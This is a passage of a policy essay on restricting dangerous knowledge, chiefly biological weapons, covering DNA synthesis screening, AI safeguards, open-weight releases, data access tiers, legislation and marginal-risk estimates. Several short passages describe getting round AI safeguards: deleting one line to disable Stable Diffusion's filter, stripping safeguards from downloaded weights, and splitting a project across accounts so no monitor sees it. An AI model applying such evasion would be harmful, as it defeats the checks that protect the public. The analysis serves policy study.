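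US law on screening is patchy. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, sets out the conditions on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from firms that followed the framework. Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

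Nine days later, President Trump's order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. Legis1 (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service could find no replacement as of July 2026, and ASPR was still promising one in September. The framework does not cover companies that spend their own money, although an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has partly filled the gap with voluntary standards.

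Many people want Congress to make screening compulsory:

- ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for clearer legal authority to regulate synthesis outside federally funded work.
- Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would cover every company selling synthetic DNA to US customers. As AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes it, the bill would also require audits and tests in which people try to get past the checks.
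- In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calling for a mandate.

Compulsory screening would still have limits. The companies need to know which sequences are dangerous, and a list of known pathogens may not identify something new. An American law also would not cover foreign companies selling to foreign customers.

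### Code as speech

American supporters of open science also argue that the Constitution protects much of this knowledge. Their best-known case began in February 1995, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program. The arms export rules of the time required him to treat the program like a physical weapon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel became the first to hold that source code, the form in which programmers write software, counts as speech. Patel later ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

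An appeal court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, found that the rules worked as a licensing system for publication and gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The dissent treated exporting code as supplying a tool rather than expressing an idea (Samson, *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice, et al*). The rules were inconsistent on this point. The law professor Robert Post noted that posting encryption code online usually required a licence but exporting the same code in a printed book did not, and he discussed how courts might analyse each case (Post, 2000).

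The appeal court withdrew its opinion later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2003 Patel dismissed the rest of the lawsuit because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, leaving only a trial judge's reasoning from the case.

Even if all courts accepted that code is speech, governments could still regulate some of it. The article in *The Progressive* was undisputedly speech, and a judge still blocked its publication. The free-speech argument is strongest against requirements for official permission to publish that have few safeguards. It is much weaker against section 842(p), which punishes people for helping with a crime, and it hardly applies to regulating a company that sells DNA. Outside the United States, the argument's strength depends on each country's law.

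### When materials are common

This position works best when the materials are scarce, as plutonium is, and less well in biology, where they are not. The 2004 committee accepted that many laboratories could produce enough of a pathogen to cause deaths and panic, and that no clear line separates defensive knowledge from offensive knowledge. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, argues that AI, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation are spreading abilities that only state programmes used to have. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan has warned that "Information will kill us in the techno-terrorist age". If almost anyone can get the materials, a lack of knowledge may be the last barrier left.

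Supporters of openness reply that much of this knowledge is already as widespread as the materials. The 2004 committee observed that scientists around the world have it, so American restrictions would mainly hold back Americans. Governments can also create new bottlenecks, such as DNA screening, and US law already requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register. Finally, governments can prepare to respond quickly, which can make attacks less damaging and gives attackers who expect such a response less reason to try. The Belfer Center recommends monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, sequencing samples continuously and preparing to produce vaccines quickly.

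This reply is good for knowledge that is already public, but weaker for a new discovery that only one laboratory has made. The Belfer Center itself wants to limit access to the riskiest biological data, as well as control materials and build resilience. The Corson panel's approach also allows some restrictions. A discovery with an immediate use in weapons, known only to one American laboratory, could meet all four of the panel's tests if terrorists are substituted for the Soviet Union.

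The government could classify a discovery if it had paid for the work. After September 2001, President George W. Bush gave the health, agriculture and environment departments the power to classify information. But apart from nuclear data and patent applications, officials cannot classify what a private laboratory discovers with its own money. Supporters of this position would have to either extend that power to private biology, which would bring their position closer to the born-secret rule, or trust the laboratory to decide for itself.

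## The case for special controls on AI

Someone could accept every argument for open science and still want tighter controls on AI systems than on libraries or universities. People who hold this fourth position argue that AI can help people build weapons in ways that published information can't, and that a company running an AI model can control it more precisely than anyone can control a book.

### More than a library

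A library is most useful to readers who already know what to look for. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) compares search engines with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. A language model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and point out a problem the user had not thought to ask about. The user can also describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong.

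A good supervisor does all of this too, but has only a few students, knows their names and may wonder why one of them keeps asking about a particular toxin. A chatbot is available to anyone at any hour, and it will answer the hundredth question as readily as the first unless its developer has built in checks.

Sandbrink gave Aum Shinrikyo as an example. One hypothesis is that the cult failed with biological weapons because its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the agent the cult wanted to make. ChatGPT readily explained the point when Sandbrink tested it in June 2023. The cult had other problems, so a correct answer might not have been enough.

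How much AI can help depends on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Sandbrink thought AI assistants could help little with physical skill, or "somatic" tacit knowledge, but more with "weak" tacit knowledge, which is merely unwritten, and "communal" tacit knowledge, which is spread among specialists in different fields. Laboratory robots might eventually reduce the need for manual skill. AI agents that plan and run research could also let a small group do the work of a large one, and so avoid the trouble the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had coordinating large teams in secret.

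Most of this was speculative in 2023, as Sandbrink acknowledged. Models have since become far more capable, and researchers have run trials to measure how much they help.

### Language models and design tools

Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tool" for an AI system that learns from biological data and helps scientists design proteins or other biological agents. These tools may give experts new abilities, whereas the main worry about language models is that they let more people do what experts can already do.

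Over 50 specialists who met in Washington in June 2025 drew much the same distinction, between "diffusion" and "amplification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The federation concluded that policymakers should not copy a single approach from older weapons controls, because the two risks involve different people and different points of intervention.

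*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) explains why rules written for language models fit biological design tools badly. The figures in this table come from the paper.

| | Language models | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | More people gain existing abilities | Experts gain new abilities |
| Who develops them | A few large companies | Many university groups and start-ups around the world |
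| Cost of training one example | About $63 million for GPT-4 | About $10,000 for RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures |
| Usual form of release | The leading models are mostly hosted | Often open to download |

Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models that take more than a certain amount of computing to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. Training RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.4% of that. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but any similar threshold would also miss models like RoseTTAFold.

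Design tools could also weaken controls that rely on lists of known dangers, such as the Australia Group's export list and the screening of DNA orders, because a new design might not resemble anything listed. Sandbrink also feared that governments, which have often found biological weapons too unreliable to use, would find more predictable ones more appealing.

Moulange and colleagues knew of no recorded attempt to misuse a design tool, and expected the first threat to come from well-funded experts, since making and delivering a biological weapon was still difficult. The technology has since advanced quickly. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wrote in September that scientists had recently shown AI can help produce novel viruses. A language model can also operate a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it.

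### Control over a hosted model

The second claim is that these controls are relatively easy to apply. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, close accounts and look for worrying patterns across a conversation. If it discovers a gap in its safeguards, it can fix the gap for every user at once.

Mistaken refusals by a chatbot also do less damage than mistaken refusals by the British screening scheme. A wrongly refused student loses a place on a course, and perhaps a career, while a wrongly refused user loses one answer and can still use the chatbot for everything else. Even if safeguards on hosted models prevented only a little harm, they could therefore be more worthwhile than screening students or censoring journals.

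These controls still have drawbacks. Small losses add up when a service has hundreds of millions of users, and monitoring means a company scans private conversations, which many librarians would refuse to do with borrowing records. A patient user can also split a project among several accounts and companies so that nobody sees all of it.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, can be downloaded, lack these advantages because the developer doesn't run them. Anyone who downloads one can also remove its safeguards and pass on the altered version. Moulange and colleagues gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose safety filter users could disable by deleting one line of code. A company can lose control of a hosted model in the same way if somebody steals its weights, so protecting them is as important as filtering the model's answers.

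### Thresholds, safeguards and verified access

Several leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic's first such threshold for weapons is about wider access. It covers models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released its Opus 4 model in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and was mainly worried about biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay on the costs and benefits of open release, quotes the policy and mentions a higher threshold for models that could help experts speed up weapons research itself.

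Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they use separate AI programs, called classifiers, to check what the user types and what the model answers. Staff can also investigate accounts that the software flags.

A vaccine researcher may ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also obstruct the researcher. Verified access is meant to solve this, because a virologist who has proved their identity and workplace could get answers that an anonymous user would not. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that developers grade access by risk, keep logs and watch for unusual behaviour. Sandbrink warned, however, that giving some people exclusive access could deepen inequality. A careful scientist at a little-known university may have more trouble proving their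 credentials than a careless one at a famous university.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which models genomes, were trained without some data on viruses, and both did worse on tasks involving those viruses.

Nearly all of this began as voluntary policy, and the Belfer Center doubts that voluntary policy is enough. It notes that some companies have weakened their safety measures, and that an independent review in July 2026 gave no leading developer a grade above C+. Companies have a commercial reason to guard against cyberattacks because they are often the victims. The usual economic argument for regulation applies to biological attacks, because they would mostly harm people who have no connection with the company, so a developer that spends heavily on preventing one mainly helps its competitors.

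### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed proposal for controlling training data. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model might learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the levels below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted, with optional monitoring |
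| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloading |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Proof of identity, physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure computing system |
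| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, inside a secure system with the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and only results that had passed a safety check could leave. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, although nobody uses it to train large AI models.

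Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. These would cover only new data, and they would bind companies as well as scientists with federal grants, which would avoid one of the main gaps in the 2026 policy on pathogen research. Scientists would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The board would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

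The proposal to control sensitive data suits biological design tools because data is one of the few scarce resources needed to build them. Almost any laboratory can afford the computing, but producing good data on how a virus behaves takes money and expertise. Controlling the most sensitive data would also make it less risky to release open models, since users would have less data to retrain them with.

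The scheme assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous property to learn it. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that this may be wrong, since some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn the other dangerous properties from ordinary data, the levels will need revising. The scheme also needs other countries to join, because researchers can share data across borders instantly.

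In November 2026 a team led by University Medical Center Mainz also recommended graded access to pathogen data, as one of a series of safeguards running from training data to the manufacture of biological products. According to idw's *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026), the team warned against blanket restrictions.

### Models as exports

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to control exports of AI models through its AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered advanced chips. The rule would have restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025 the commerce secretary announced that the department would withdraw the rule, and the controls on weights never took effect. The Belfer Center notes that the government kept a separate rule limiting exports of certain DNA synthesis tools and software.

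The exemption matched the usual treatment of published information in export control. But it also let developers avoid the licence requirement by publishing a model's weights, which makes the model impossible to control.

The rules for design tools are even less clear. Moulange and colleagues pointed out that the State Department's arms export rules lack the Commerce Department's exemption for material published online. They could not tell how the two sets of rules together applied to a design tool a university had already published.

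On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

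Neither country's approach would do much to stop an amateur from getting help with a weapon. Both focus on transfers of closed technology abroad, and both exempt the downloadable models that an amateur could use without supervision.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to stop their models from helping with weapons. California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, though California makes an exception for information already public elsewhere. In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, but the review covered only cybersecurity. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

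Some bills in Congress address weapons directly, but they would mostly require studies. One would have the Department of Homeland Security assess how terrorists might use generative AI, including for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another would require a national health strategy against the misuse of AI.

Three broader proposals would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

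- The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have required developers to assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent checkers, but developers would need government approval before they released an advanced model.
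- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced their plan on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the act was still a discussion draft in early December.

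As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three proposals target dangerous models in general rather than weapons in particular. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be an obvious candidate for blocking, but the regulator would have to decide how much help is too much. The power to block a release would matter most for open-weight models, because blocking the release would be the government's last chance to act. Bills that focus on the most advanced general models could miss small design tools. Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

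### Would users just switch models?

Critics object that strict controls on the best hosted models will send users to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which neither American companies nor American regulators can supervise. Those models trail the leaders by only months. If that gap has held, open models have probably passed the level that worried Anthropic in May 2025. Scientists frustrated by the controls may also switch, and their work would then help improve models that lack safeguards.

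*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* roughly estimates that releasing the weights of models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping those models behind good safeguards. Most of the estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay takes to have killed about 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1% a year would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.3%, or pandemics worse than COVID-19. Nobody has good evidence for either probability.

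The essay nevertheless concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep much more powerful AI under human control. That conclusion depends on believing that AI has roughly a 30% chance of taking control from humans. Someone who thinks a takeover is far less likely, but accepts the estimate of deaths, should oppose the release.

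Supporters of controls reply that the strongest models should keep their safeguards even if people can get dangerous help elsewhere. Removing the safeguards would give a would-be attacker the best available help in its most convenient form. Switching to a large open model is harder for amateurs than for a government laboratory, because running one takes expensive hardware or a willing host, and retraining it takes some skill. Verified access would also give legitimate scientists less reason to switch to models without controls.

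This reply works as long as hosted models can do something important that open ones can't. As open models catch up, safeguards on any one generation of hosted models mainly delay misuse. Governments could use the delay to set up defences that work whichever model an attacker has, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders.

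## The case for holding AI to the same test as other sources

People who hold the fifth position argue that if AI systems need restricting because they make it easier to build a weapon, the same reasoning applies to search engines, chemistry textbooks, recorded lectures and biology degrees. A degree probably helps more than the others, since it includes years of supervised practice, yet almost nobody wants to license biology degrees. Anyone who wants to restrict AI but not these other sources needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to all of them.

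Shariati challenged Carrigan in much the same way when he asked where controls on teaching would stop. The argument doesn't show that AI is harmless. Supporters of AI controls can reply that an AI that patiently tutors anyone differs from a book, but they then have to show that the difference is large enough to matter.

### Substitutes and blockers

*Propaganda or Science*, a GPT-4-era essay about whether governments should ban powerful open-weight models, proposes two tests. The substitution test is whether a model gives people information they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless, for example, because encyclopedias explain it too. The blocker test is whether a lack of information is what stops people from building a weapon. For an atomic bomb, the main obstacle is probably getting enriched uranium, so governments can control uranium without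 restricting physics textbooks.

The essay applied these tests to the evidence in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It found that the paper relied on statements by AI companies whose data outsiders could not see, and on an experiment with no control group, so nobody can tell what the participants would have found with a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a similar criticism, and asked policymakers to support precise accounts of how AI leads to physical harm and experiments with clear controls.

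It is hard to judge whether other sources can substitute for AI, because the answer depends on who is asking. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that much of what chatbots reveal is already available to "anyone with above average search capabilities", but many people lack those skills. A fact that a specialist can find in an afternoon may be out of reach for an amateur who doesn't know what to search for.

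The blocker test has a different problem. An attacker has to get past every obstacle, so the chances of getting past each one multiply. The essay instead treats difficulty as a sum, so that if other obstacles make up 99.9% of it, AI can remove only the remaining 0.1%. Suppose two independent obstacles each stop 99 people out of 100, so one person in 10,000 gets past both. If AI removes one of them, one in 100 succeeds, a hundredfold increase even though the other obstacle is as difficult as before. The test is conclusive only when the remaining obstacle stops nearly everyone, as a lack of uranium does. Many of the biosecurity experts whom Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, thought biology has no single obstacle of that kind.

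Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, disagrees. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI changes none of this. If he is right, AI fails the blocker test however well it teaches. His argument is stronger for governments and organised movements, which have their own people to protect, than for a person who wants to kill indiscriminately.

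### Marginal risk

Both tests are shortcuts to one quantity. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that a developer releases an AI model in one and not in the other. The marginal risk of the release is the expected harm in the first world minus the expected harm in the second. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly:

people able to try × share who intend harm × chance of success × harm if an attack succeeds

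If everyone could get the same help elsewhere, the release changes none of the four terms and the marginal risk is zero (the substitution test). If one term is close to zero, raising the others makes little difference (the blocker test).

The same calculation works for a university course. Suppose a country is considering expanding its biology degrees, a company is considering releasing an AI model, and each would give 50,000 more people the ability to attempt an attack. All the figures in this table are invented.

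| | Before either change | Added by more degrees | Added by the AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to try | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share who try in a given year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 10% | 5%, and the original 100,000 people rise to 12% |
| Deaths from a successful attack | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
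| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |

The degrees change only the number of people able to try, while the AI release also changes who those people are and how often they succeed. Its new users are less competent than graduates because they have had no supervised practice, but in this example more of them mean harm. The release also gives some help to people who were already capable, which accounts for 200 of the 1,200 deaths.

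The result depends heavily on the users' intent. If the AI's new users were no more likely than graduates to want to hurt anyone, the release would add 450 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the degrees would. A trial that measures how much better people perform with AI can't show what they would do with that ability.

Chatbot users could be either more or less likely than science students to attempt an attack. A degree takes years, so few people would enrol in order to carry one out, whereas an angry person can open a chatbot the same evening. But a trained biologist might think of using a disease as a weapon, which may never occur to someone with no scientific background.

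### A published estimate

Righetti made a calculation of this kind with real estimates. It covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a known virus, and it divides their chance of success into several stages. It assumes that a future AI system has no added safeguards and passes two thresholds. In a randomised trial, the system enables 10 more in every 100 science graduates to make such a virus in a laboratory, and a panel of judges finds that it helps people plan an attack competently.

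| | Baseline | After AI passes both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates able to make the virus | 1% | 11% |
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates able to make it | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Biologists with doctorates who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| People able to carry out the project | 89,000 | 981,000 |
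| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Righetti assumed that biologists with doctorates are more likely than other people to attempt an attack, partly because they know it is possible and expect to succeed. Most of the people the AI makes capable have less training, so each adds less risk.

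The estimate also assumes that people with less training become twice as likely to try once AI has improved their chances. This assumption is plausible, but no trial of laboratory skill could confirm it. Multiplying the central figures together suggests that the assumption accounts for nearly half of the added risk.

One answer to the consistency argument comes from these figures. By the same rough multiplication, a million more science graduates would add only a few dozen expected deaths a year, far fewer than the 12,000 added by the AI. But doubling the number of biologists with doctorates would add more than a thousand a year, because they account for most of the baseline risk. Nobody proposes to cap biology doctorates for this reason, presumably because these biologists also develop vaccines and treatments.

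These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. They had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The data are best on how many people hold the relevant degrees and how deadly natural epidemics have been, while the figures for intent are mostly judgement.

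A second scenario, in which AI or other tools also help to discover new viruses, gives 52,000 expected deaths a year. The number of capable people stays the same, and the increase comes mainly from assuming that an epidemic would kill four times as many people. A biological design tool could therefore pose a high marginal risk even if very few people knew how to use it.

### Public information in the law

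California has written a version of the substitution test into law. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish plans for addressing "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form" elsewhere, as long as that other source is not itself a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). Lawmakers added this exception by amendment, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

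An earlier bill had a similar exception but much stricter duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from one of these weapons. The bill excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources.

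Many people thought SB 1047 exempted all public information, and *my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described it that way. A commenter disagreed, because a developer could still have been liable for revealing public information that an ordinary person would not have found. SB 53 drops the ordinary-person test, so an obscure paper could count as a public source, but only if it offers the information in a similar form.

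The form matters because AI can assemble scattered facts. If a model takes 20 facts from 20 published papers, puts them in order and explains them to a beginner, each fact is public but the explanation may not exist anywhere else. The US government made the same argument about scattered facts against *The Progressive* in 1979. SB 53 does not define "substantially similar form". On a plain reading, the exception would cover a model that repeats a textbook page, but probably not one that works out why a particular user's experiment failed, since that answer isn't published anywhere.

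Some European rules instead compare an AI model with other models. The European Commission counts "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers who sign it can meet these duties. They don't have to follow the code's rules against theft and leaks for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. They can also skip publishing summaries of their safety work for models that count as "similarly safe or safer", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

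Some developers make the same comparison in their own testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam, a new model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model. The developer used the result as one input in judging the marginal risk of releasing Beam.

Comparing one model with another makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is available. As a general rule, however, it can allow many small increases to add up to an unacceptable risk, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. If every new model may be 5% riskier than the last, the fifteenth release brings the risk to more than double its starting level, although no single developer has added much. SB 53 avoids this by not counting other foundation models as public sources, but it may then hold a developer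 responsible for help that anyone could get from a rival's model.

### Leaving AI alone

Supporters of consistency draw two different conclusions. One is that AI should be freely available because search engines and textbooks are. *AI Biorisk*, an essay from early 2024, argues that software is a form of knowledge and spreads as knowledge does. It accepts quality standards for AI in particular uses, such as medical devices, and compares them to the rules on which textbooks public schools may adopt. It says that requiring approval before any model may exist would be more like banning unapproved textbooks from the internet. Because terrorists ignore regulations, it argues, a government enforcing that requirement against them would have to remove open models and many scientific datasets from the internet and block foreign copies. The essay instead proposes controlling the physical steps, through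 compulsory screening of DNA orders, export controls on machines that make DNA, and identity checks at laboratories that run experiments by remote instruction.

Critics can accept those physical controls and still object to the conclusion. A filter that some terrorists can get around with effort may still stop less capable ones. The physical controls are also incomplete, since US law does not yet require every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

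*Propaganda or Science* argues that if open AI sped up cures for several cancers, the benefits could outweigh the harm from even a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. But an AI that can do that much for cancer research could probably also help someone who wants to cause harm. And anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, whereas the people most worried about AI are thinking of diseases that do.

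The deepest objection is that a society may have left a source free because controlling it would mean giving up too much, not because its risk was acceptable. In the invented example, a government could avoid 500 expected deaths a year by cancelling the new degree places, but 50,000 people would lose an education. A filter that removed half of the AI's added risk would avoid 600 deaths, but the AI would refuse to answer some questions. The same test could therefore support restricting the AI while leaving the degrees alone.

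### Judging every enabler by its effects

The other conclusion is that governments should judge all enablers, old and new, by how much they add to the risk. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sets out conditions for restricting an AI capability that would work for other sources too. The potential harm must be high, other measures must be insufficient, and there must be a targeted way to intervene, so that the restriction doesn't block more legitimate use than misuse. A general ban on teaching chemistry would fail the last condition. The paper notes that export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their ingredients, not information about toxicity.

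In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) apply the idea to AI. They think thresholds based on computing power miss dangerous specialised systems. They would instead ask whether somebody intends to use a system as a weapon, or whether it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause harm or "materially facilitate" it. They would use regularly updated tests to find out.

The main worry about this approach is its breadth. A design tool in a vaccine laboratory might have the capability that Gupta and Reddie describe even if everyone who uses it is trying to prevent disease. Outside AI, a good university biology department would also "materially facilitate" harm if one of its graduates turned to terrorism. Lewis recalls that people working on early controls for biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological agents. A regulator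 who looks only at possible effects will keep finding legitimate activities that could contribute to harm, so the test must also count benefits and the burden of control.

The other difficulty is measuring AI's contribution. The Federation of American Scientists reports that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that governments use computing thresholds because officials can count computing. A developer can check in advance whether a model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, but not whether it will cause 1,200 expected deaths a year or 305,000. A regulator who had to prove the number of expected deaths before acting might never act.

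## How far lack of knowledge has held weapons programmes back

Whether controls on knowledge can work depends partly on how often a lack of knowledge has stopped anyone from building these weapons. Studies of several governments and one well-funded cult that tried to build them offer some evidence. A programme's scientists may not know how to design the weapon, or they may have a good design but lack the skill to make it work. A programme can also employ people with all the necessary knowledge and fail because it manages them badly. Censorship could help keep designs from a programme, and control of training could help keep it from gaining the skills, but neither has much to do with bad management.

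### Three physicists and the open literature

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret test of whether a country without access to classified information could design an atomic bomb. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records, from which officials removed nearly all the technical content.

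The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only open publications and unclassified computing and technical help. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression.

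They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Under the born-secret rule, the design was classified from the moment they worked it out, although all their sources were public.

Even in the 1960s, capable physicists designed a bomb without access to secret information. They had two advantages over the scientists of the Manhattan Project. They could read 20 years of published research in related fields, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which no censor could have hidden after August 1945.

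The experiment did not show that just anyone could do it. When an audience asked Frank whether any three physicists would have succeeded, he suggested that they would not. The laboratory was selective in hiring, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked in a well-equipped laboratory with no hostile government looking for them.

Frank's verdict rested on expert judgement, since nobody built or tested the device. The final report assumed that the imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium, and named the plutonium as the main expense. It put the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million in the money of the time, plus $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred, which was far more than the cost of the design work that three people could do.

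### The skill behind a working weapon

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made the best-known argument that written knowledge is not enough to build nuclear weapons. They drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections of their work, and concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial. They argued that if every designer stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make these weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

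Their best example is Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because the task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

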